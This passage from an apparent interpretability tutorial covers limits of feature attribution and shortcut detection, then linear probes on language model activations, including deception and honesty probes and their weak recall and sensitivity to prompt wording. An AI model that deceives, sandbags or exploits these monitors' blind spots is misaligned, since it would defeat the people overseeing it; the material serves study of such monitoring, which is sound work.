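TCAV measures how much a class depends on user-supplied concepts, such as "stripes". Only participants who saw TCAV's results and knew what to look for rejected the bad classifiers. The other explanations made people more cautious than no explanation did, but their median response of 3 indicates indecision, and many engineers would go ahead with a model that nobody objects to.

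*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. It reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some types may be effective. Even so, clean-looking heatmaps don't show that a classifier is free of shortcuts.

### The impossibility theorem

The tests so far can show that a particular method fails on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit that applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Linear here means that when the score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both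 properties.

The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can take a range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, and linear models don't.

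The problem appears even in a model with a single feature x. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's score at 1 minus its score at 0.

| Model | Score | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 | The score rises |
| B | the smaller of 1.5x and 2 − x | 1 | The score falls |
| C | the smaller of 2x and 1 | 1 | No change |
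| D | 2 − x | −1 | The score falls |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. B and D behave the same way there but have attributions of opposite sign. The attribution depends on the model's behavior along the path from the baseline to the input, which may have little to do with its behavior near the input.

Suppose a user knows only that the attribution is 1 and has to decide between A and B. If she says "B" with probability h, she is right with probability h when the model is B and with probability 1 − h when it is A. The two always add up to 1, which she could also achieve by tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under their assumptions such a pair of models exists for any two behaviours one might want to distinguish, at any input. In the language of statistical tests,

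specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right if the model behaves in one way, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance if it behaves in the other.

This rules out two common inferences: that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the score, and that an attribution of zero means the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues mention an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone couldn't support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

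The theorem concerns the worst case. Real training may rarely produce a model like B, in which case attributions would usually be informative. However, Bilodeau and colleagues study a very simple family of models, with scores of the form axⁿ − x where a is random. They show that, under certain conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time.

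They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the score changed, and checked whether attributions could have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel rarely has much effect.

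Some tasks remain possible. Any of these methods is reliable for a linear model. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, by definition. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs and look at the answers. If the score can't change faster than L times the change in a feature, n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

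1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect where there is none. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number grows exponentially when several features may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features. The theorem is therefore an argument for deciding on the question before choosing the method. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark can change the watermark and see.

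### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A faithful explanation of one model can still mislead readers about the data or about other models. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same prediction task using diabetes data. The two models' predictions matched 94% of the time, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who received the same prediction from both.

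The same happened with counterfactuals. In a data set of German loan applicants, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. Fewer than half of those that reversed the decision of a boosted decision tree model also reversed the decision of a logistic regression. For the breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none of this kind.

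Training only requires the boundary to separate the examples. Its exact position between and beyond them depends on the type of model and on settings that the developer chose for other reasons. For example, the snow classifier and the muzzle classifier from the wolf example agree on the four typical photographs but rely on different features. Many explanation methods run the classifier on inputs unlike any training example, so their results reflect arbitrary details of the boundary.

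Bordt and colleagues conclude that a bank legally required to explain why it refused a loan can choose among equally accurate models and equally defensible explanation methods to get an explanation that suits it. An outside examiner would do better to query the model directly. They accept that explanations are useful for debugging, where everyone has the same goal. There, differences between explanations give information about each model. These differences become a problem when someone treats one model's explanation as a finding about loans or diabetes. Training several models and keeping only what their explanations share would be a partial safeguard.

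### From single images to a claim about the model

An explanation covers one input, but the interesting claim is usually about the whole model, for example that it recognises wolves by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can draw such conclusions from explanations of individual inputs. They deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies and asked 27 participants whether they trusted it, before and after showing them LIME's explanations. The explanations marked the snow behind the animals, and fewer participants trusted the classifier after seeing them.

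This 2016 result did much to establish explanations as a way of finding shortcuts. It was an easy case compared with the later study of 200 people, because snow is visible, has a name, and appeared in the photographs participants saw.

What people learn about a model from its explanations depends heavily on which inputs they look at. If a cue appears in one photograph in a hundred, explanations of ten random photographs have only about a 10% chance of including it, and explanations of a hundred have a 63% chance. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure that selects a small set of predictions whose explanations are representative and don't repeat each other.

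A different solution is to compute heatmaps for a large number of images and let a program sort them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, groups similar heatmaps, so that a person has to inspect only the groups. Heatmaps that mark the same corner are similar even if the photographs aren't, which makes a recurring cue easy to spot. In this way they discovered that an image classifier recognised horses by a tag that named the source of the photograph. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his questioner's face and posture.)

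Clustering heatmaps can find a cue that nobody had thought of, if the cue appears in the images and the attribution method marks it. It would probably miss a blurred background. It can also raise false alarms, because heatmaps sometimes highlight a tag that the network ignores. A suspicious group of heatmaps is therefore a hypothesis to test next on the classifier itself.

### Editing the cue

Once a researcher suspects a particular cue, the most direct test is to remove it from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and compare the answers. For the wolf classifier, this means setting the snow brightness by hand in all six photographs of the earlier table:

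| Photographs | Correct answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 6 | |
| Snow lowered to 0.1 | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Snow raised to 0.9 | 3 of 6 | 3 |

The classifier labels every animal a husky without snow and a wolf with it. Accuracy falls by only one photograph each time because the edits also correct a mistake. Lowering the snow, for example, makes the classifier mislabel two wolves as huskies but label the husky in snow correctly. It therefore helps to count changed labels as well as measure accuracy. On the four typical photographs, where snow and species coincide, lowering the snow cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. The spurious score is 1, since adding snow to the three photographs originally labelled "husky" changes all their labels to "wolf".

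Real photographs are harder to edit cleanly. Painting over a source tag removes the tag but also adds a patch that the network has never seen, and Hooker and colleagues' figures show how much unfamiliar images can lower accuracy. A patch of the same size elsewhere in the photograph serves as a control. If it changes few answers and the patch over the tag changes many, the network was relying on the tag. Pasting the tag into photographs of other things also shows whether the tag alone can produce the answer "horse".

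These edits show that the existing classifier depends on the cue. Only retraining can show whether the cue was necessary. The researcher removes the cue from the training images, or adds it to a random half of every class so that it no longer predicts the class, and trains a new classifier. A wolf classifier trained on muzzle length alone can get all six photographs right with a threshold of 0.6, so the snow was unnecessary. If accuracy on images without the cue had stayed low after retraining, the training photographs would have contained too little other information for the network to learn from.

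Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took both steps in their work on fine texture, described earlier. They filtered the texture out of the test images and found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network depended on it. They also retrained on filtered images and found that most of that dependence was avoidable.

A retrained classifier may also replace one shortcut with another, as the pneumonia model could have replaced asthma with wheezing. If horses in the training photographs usually stand behind a fence, a network retrained without the source tag may rely on the fence instead. The search for cues therefore has to start again with the new classifier.

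## Training a probe on a language model's activations

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers because they measure the network at many points without influencing it.

Those probes predicted the same classes as the network itself. A language model instead predicts the next token, and neither its outputs nor the entries of its activations are labeled with variables such as "true" or "deceptive". The investigator therefore has to choose a variable, collect texts with known values of it, run the model on them, record the activations and train a classifier to predict the variable. Training always produces some direction, even for a variable that the model doesn't compute.

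A probe can be worth training because a model's answers don't always reflect what its activations contain. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), five language models judged whether pieces of Python code had security flaws. Their yes/no answers were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Probes trained on the same models' activations were right 72% to 77% of the time, though the test code came from the same collection as their training examples.

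### Conditions for a claim about the model

A claim about a model has to be specific before anyone can test it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that it must name the model, the layer, the variable and the data. In their definition, a layer represents a variable y linearly if there are weights W and constants b for which

average of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

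Here h(x) is the activation for input x, the average runs over the chosen data, and ε is the error one tolerates. Meeting this definition establishes only that a linear probe can read the variable on those data. Six conditions together support a stronger claim:

| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier can read the variable | A powerful probe computes the variable itself | Compare linear and nonlinear probes |
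| The labels match the variable | The probe learns to recognise an instruction or a fact about the world instead of a state of the model | Check the model's own answers on each example |
| The score exceeds what the text gives away | A word count would do as well | Train simple classifiers on the text |
| The probe doesn't rest on a shortcut | The probe responds to length, topic or style | Change the suspected cue and see whether the score moves |
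| The result holds on new data | The probe works only on texts like its training examples | Test it on texts from other sources |
| The model uses the variable | The information is present but has no effect | Change the activations and see whether the output changes |

The last condition applies only to claims about mechanism. An alarm can do without it, but has to work on new data.

Labels for an honesty probe are easy to get wrong because a model's false answer may be a lie or a mistake. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes on MASK, a benchmark in which a model answers neutral questions and then faces pressure to answer differently. They kept only the questions the model had answered correctly without pressure, so a false answer was unlikely to come from ignorance.

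For a spam probe, they kept only the emails that the model itself classified correctly. In those emails, whether the email is spam always matches whether the model judged it to be spam, just as snow and species coincided in the typical wolf photographs. The probe could be detecting either one, and emails that the model misclassifies would be needed to tell them apart.

### Choices in building a probe

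A contrastive pair consists of two inputs that differ in the variable and in as little else as possible. Pairs keep topic and length the same in both classes, so a probe can't use either to tell the classes apart. However, it can still use the wording that creates the contrast.

Pairs also affect cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. If a pair is split between the training and test sets, the test set contains a text almost identical to a training example. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps pairs together when choosing a layer for its probes of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and high-stakes situations.

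#### Tokens and pooling

A text of 200 tokens gives 200 activations at each layer, so the investigator has to decide which tokens to use and how to combine them into one score. This second step is called pooling, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines several versions. Suppose a probe gives the six tokens of text A the scores 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, and every token of text B a score of 2:

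| Pooling | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum | 6 | 2 |
| Last token | 0 | 2 |
| Highest mean of three consecutive tokens | 2 | 2 |

The maximum finds a brief signal that the mean dilutes, but it is more likely to give a false alarm on a long text. The rolling mean is a compromise between the two. An attention probe instead learns how to weight the tokens, using one vector to set the weights and another to score the tokens.

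The best choice depends on the variable. In the code-security experiment, the maximum or a rolling version of it did best in cross-validation for all five models, perhaps because a flaw is often confined to a few tokens. The mean may work better for a property of the whole text, such as its tone.

#### Layer

Linear probes often work best in the middle layers, according to Lee and colleagues' survey, but the best layer varies. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers, researchers have probed layer 31 for high-stakes conversations, layer 33 for truthfulness and layer 50 for honesty.

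Trying all 80 layers and reporting the best test score would overstate how well the probe works, because some of the differences between layers are due to chance. The layer should therefore be chosen using data outside the test set. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) goes further by picking the layer where probes trained on one domain work best on others, so a cue specific to one domain is less likely to determine the choice.

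#### Estimator and regularisation

The same study compared difference of means, LDA and logistic regression (the three estimators from the heartbeat example) and settled on logistic regression with averaged tokens. Difference of means has the advantage of needing no settings. Logistic regression needs a penalty because a few hundred examples with several thousand entries each are nearly always linearly separable, even with random labels, so a perfect score on the training examples is not evidence that the activations encode the label.

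Researchers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tried four strengths within the training set. The code-security study tried three, and the strongest worked best for every model, so an even stronger one might have done better.

#### Number of examples

Examples of serious misbehaviour may be rare, while examples of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether training on the extra ordinary examples improves a probe. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was less than 0.01.

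Tyagi and Heimersheim also had another language model write more spam examples. Doubling the number of positive examples raised the AUROC by 0.026, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated emails. Spam is a simple concept for current models, as they acknowledge, so a subtler kind of misbehaviour may need more examples.

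### A deception probe from start to finish

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect when a model intends to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method and apply it to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open-weight model.

The training data are about 200 short factual statements. Each appears after two different system prompts (instructions at the start of a conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's response instead of letting the model write one, so the response is identical in both cases.

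The probe receives activations only from the response, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe given activations from those tokens could separate the classes perfectly by detecting the word. Without them, the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect on later tokens. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because attention can carry information about the word into the response.

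The researchers also leave out the last five tokens of the response. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still continue with something true or false. Once the statement is complete, a supposedly deceptive speaker has visibly told the truth. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which uses the same method with 306 pairs, gives the intuition that the tokens that are kept capture an intention to continue truthfully or deceptively.

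Natarajan and colleagues average the remaining activations at layer 20, standardise them and fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to predict which prompt came first. The training data contains no examples of lying, so calling the resulting direction "deception" requires an additional assumption.

#### What the probe detects

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on data sets of behaviors such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. The version for Gemma 2 9B did much worse, with a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten data sets of deceptive and honest responses. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.984.

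The activations contained enough information to separate the responses. Probes trained on part of each data set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those probes may have used shortcuts specific to each data set, but the comparison shows that the direction learned from instructed pairs was often the wrong one for separating these responses.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out which choices mattered. The wording of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They tried only three layers, so this doesn't mean that any layer would work. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, but a probe that had only learned something about the wording of its prompts would produce the same pattern.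 In their own example, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation, which gives some reason to doubt their conclusion.

#### From a score to an alarm

A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold. One way to set it is to run the probe on ordinary honest responses and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. The figure to report is then recall, the share of deceptive responses that score above the threshold.

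A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives results for a deception probe that reads only the first token of the response. The table shows them with the share of honest responses flagged, which follows from the recall and the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes):

| Layer | AUROC | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
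| 20 | 0.753 | 33.4% | about 12% |
| 40 | 0.863 | 22.7% | about 1.5% |
| 44 | 0.876 | 14.0% | about 0.4% |

The layer 44 probe ranks the responses best but catches the fewest lies. Its threshold was much stricter on these responses than the layer 20 probe's, so recall alone would also be misleading. A deception probe's results are hard to judge without knowing both error rates and the data used to set the threshold.

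### How to encode the variable: Othello-GPT

A probe can fail because the investigator has defined the variable differently from how the model represents it. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move flips the opposing discs it encloses, so the colour on a square can change many times.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move sequences of 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Each token named the square where a player had placed a disc. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

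Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of black and white, their probes distinguished discs belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"):

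| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour of the disc is then m × t, with +1 for black. If the activation carries m and t along two directions, the four cases are:

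| m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | white |

The black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, but then the probe itself computes the colour. The 75% accuracy is also close to what a linear probe would achieve by recognising the empty squares, which are about half of the total, and guessing the colours of the rest.

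Nanda and colleagues call the mistake "projecting our preconceptions". A person looking at the board naturally sees discs as black or white, but the rules are the same for both players, so what matters for the next move is where the current player's discs and the opponent's discs are. A low score for a linear probe is therefore a reason to try other descriptions of the variable before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

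They also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations to flip one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can also read the board from a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, but that this model doesn't use the information to choose its moves.

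### Linear and nonlinear probes

The Othello result illustrates the main argument for linear probes. A sufficiently flexible probe can compute a variable from other information in the activations, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has already computed it. A linear probe can do far less computation itself. It also gives researchers a direction they can add to or remove from the activations to test whether the model uses it.

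Alain and Bengio found that the error of their linear probes on ResNet-50, an image network, fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. A layer can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it, so the error fell because the information became easier for a simple classifier to use. For example, the pixels of a photograph contain everything needed to recognise a lion, but a linear classifier can't use them well.

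A nonlinear probe sometimes performs little better than a linear one. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, small neural networks had nearly the same AUROC as linear probes, but the linear probes already scored at least 0.998, which left almost no room for improvement.

#### Why linear readout works

Linear probes work surprisingly often on highly nonlinear models. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to the design of language models. After an attention head computes how much to draw on each position, it moves information between positions by multiplying activations by fixed matrices. The step that turns the last activation into token scores is also a matrix multiplication. Both steps compute weighted sums, so they can pass on a variable only if it can be read from the activations as a weighted sum.

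The proof resembles the argument that a linear classifier's weights are perpendicular to its boundary. If the model reads a variable from an activation h as w·h, then the activations of two texts with the same value of w·h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The two activations therefore have the same component along w, regardless of context.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it counts something as a variable only if the model can read it linearly. It doesn't show that deception, for example, meets this condition. Saurez and colleagues also make an exception for variables that matter only in computing attention weights. Attention heads compute these weights nonlinearly, so such variables may not have a direction of this kind.

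Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the model developed a representation that the linear probe could decode, so a model with a nonlinear output can learn linear structure but doesn't have to.

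Earlier proofs, which Lee and colleagues review, apply only to the last layer, just before the model computes token scores. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially more linearly readable features than it has neurons, assuming that it represents them linearly.

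#### Where one direction is not enough

Braun considers it "almost certainly false" that language models encode every feature as a direction. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and some models represent the numbers they add along a spiral. Researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals, but none for pairs that seldom occur together in the training data, such as a company and its chief executive.

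A linear probe can correctly classify a cyclic variable, such as the day of the week, without revealing that the model represents it as a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe with seven outputs could name every day correctly. A probe that predicted the day's number from a single direction would fail, because Sunday (day 7) is next to Monday (day 1) on the circle. Two directions, one for each coordinate, would be enough to recover the day's position.

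It makes sense to train a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the investigator can look for another encoding of the variable or for a second direction. If neither helps, the model may represent the variable nonlinearly, or the nonlinear probe may be computing it from other information, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

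## Judging a probe's score against simple baselines

A probe can predict a variable with 97% accuracy even if the model does little to compute it, because the probe may have learned the task itself or the variable may be easy to predict from the text alone. Researchers check for this by comparing the probe's score with scores obtained using random labels, untrained networks and the plain text.

### Random labels and selectivity

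Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so if "dog" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising that word's tag.

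Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe scores almost as high on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo had learned the parts of speech. It also often mislabelled the singular "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combined them itself.

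Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and the word alone is a strong clue to its part of speech.

A control with random labels has to let the probe use the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the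 same position. The real labels gave a higher AUROC than the shuffled ones for all 50 probes in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so those probes detected more than position.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests suggested the opposite, so the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations carry the word's identity, which determines its random tag, so they may contribute to that success.

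### Untrained networks

Another check keeps the real labels but replaces the model with one that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights. A linear probe on the result tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as on ELMo's trained layers (96.6% on the second). The second layer's high score alone therefore doesn't show that the layer learned much in training.

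Random layers do so well because they mix the vectors of neighbouring words without destroying them, so a probe can still recover the information its task requires. However, selectivity was only 20.6 on these untrained layers, against 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. The probes apparently reached similar accuracy in different ways, with the one on the untrained layers relying more on word identity.

### Description length

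Even if accuracy is nearly the same with real and random labels, the effort needed to reach it may differ. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she needs log₂(1/p) bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

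Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so Alice sends the first portion of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next portion, and they repeat this until Bob has everything. The total is

length = t₁ × log₂K + Σ log₂(1/p)

where t₁ is the size of the first portion, K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all later labels.

With 1,000 labels in two classes, a probe that guesses at random for the first 100 examples and then gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a total of 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. If it guesses at random for the first 500 examples instead, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs five times as many labels to get there.

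Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, yet encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second tagging experiment, replacing the trained layers with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but raised the description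 length from 192 to 294 kbit.

A short description shows that the variable is easy to learn from the activations, but not that the model made it easy, because the description will also be short if one word in the prompt reveals the label.

### What activations can add to the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If probing is meant to measure how much information activations R contain about a variable T, the natural quantity is their mutual information,

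I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T | R) is what remains of it once R is known. The model computes R from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing can lose information about T but can't add any, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). This is the data-processing inequality. If every sentence also produces different activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, and the two quantities are equal.

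By this measure the activations contain exactly as much about T as the text does. The same holds for an untrained network, as long as it gives every sentence different activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a less accurate one underestimates the information. They admit that their result casts doubt on probing as a whole, and call for a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

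By this argument, it isn't an interesting finding that the activations contain the information. However, a given type of classifier, trained on a given number of examples, may be able to read a variable from the activations but not from the text. For example, whether a sentence about the capital of Peru is true depends on its words and on a fact about the world. A simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled sentences can't supply that fact, but a language model may have learned it in training. Saying that a model represents a variable then means that the model has made it easier to read, and showing this requires a comparison with the text.

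Researchers often compare a probe with a classifier trained on counts of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The two-word n-grams of "not very good" are "not very" and "very good". If the classifier uses the same labels and the same training and test split as the probe, its score shows how well wording alone predicts the labels.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can understate what the activations add, though, because they may have lost some of the baseline's information while gaining new information. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together. Suppose the baseline scores 80%, the activations alone 75%, and both together 90%. Subtraction gives −5 points, even though adding the activations to the baseline raises the score by 10 points.

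### Floor, ceiling and headroom

These comparisons have a lower reference point but no upper one. If a baseline reaches 0.60 and a probe 0.70, the probe may have recovered a quarter of what was left to find or all of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint from October 2026, therefore places each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, the ceiling is what the full input can predict, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalised score is

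normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's normalized score is 0 if it predicts only as well as the simple inputs and 1 if it recovers everything the full input allows. A negative score means the simple inputs predict better than the probe.

For example, probes of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, predicted how precisely a gene's activity can be measured, which depends partly on how much the gene varies between cells. The floor was the score of a prediction from sequencing depth alone, which is roughly how thoroughly the laboratory had sampled each cell. Scores are values of R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. On one data set the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so the normalised score is 0.21 / 0.37 = 0.57. On another it scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.97, so the normalised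 score is 0.44 / 0.84 = 0.52. The probe covered about half of the gap between floor and ceiling in both cases, although the raw scores were very different.

#### When a falling score reflects the data

Garg's main experiment used small transformers trained to carry out a meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and a sampling variance σ². The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that the network has to infer. A good analysis gives each study the weight

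w = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

and the probes predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor was what the sampling variances alone predict, while the ceiling also used the estimates. Garg generated the data, so both could be calculated exactly. The networks then received studies in which sampling noise played a much larger part than in training:

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe (R²) | Normalised score |
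|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| More sampling noise | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third on unfamiliar data, but the highest achievable score fell even more steeply because noisy estimates contain less information about τ². The probe still recovered a similar share of the available information, so its lower score isn't evidence that the representation broke down. Conditional probing would have missed this because it measures only the gain from adding the activations. With linear probes throughout, that gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the largest possible gain fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

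Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. For a study with σ² = 0.1, raising τ² from 0 to 0.4 cuts the weight from 10 to 2. With σ² = 4, the same change lowers it only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the sampling variance alone nearly determines the weight. A high probe score would then be weak evidence that the network had inferred τ². In the experiment, the floor rose by only 0.08.

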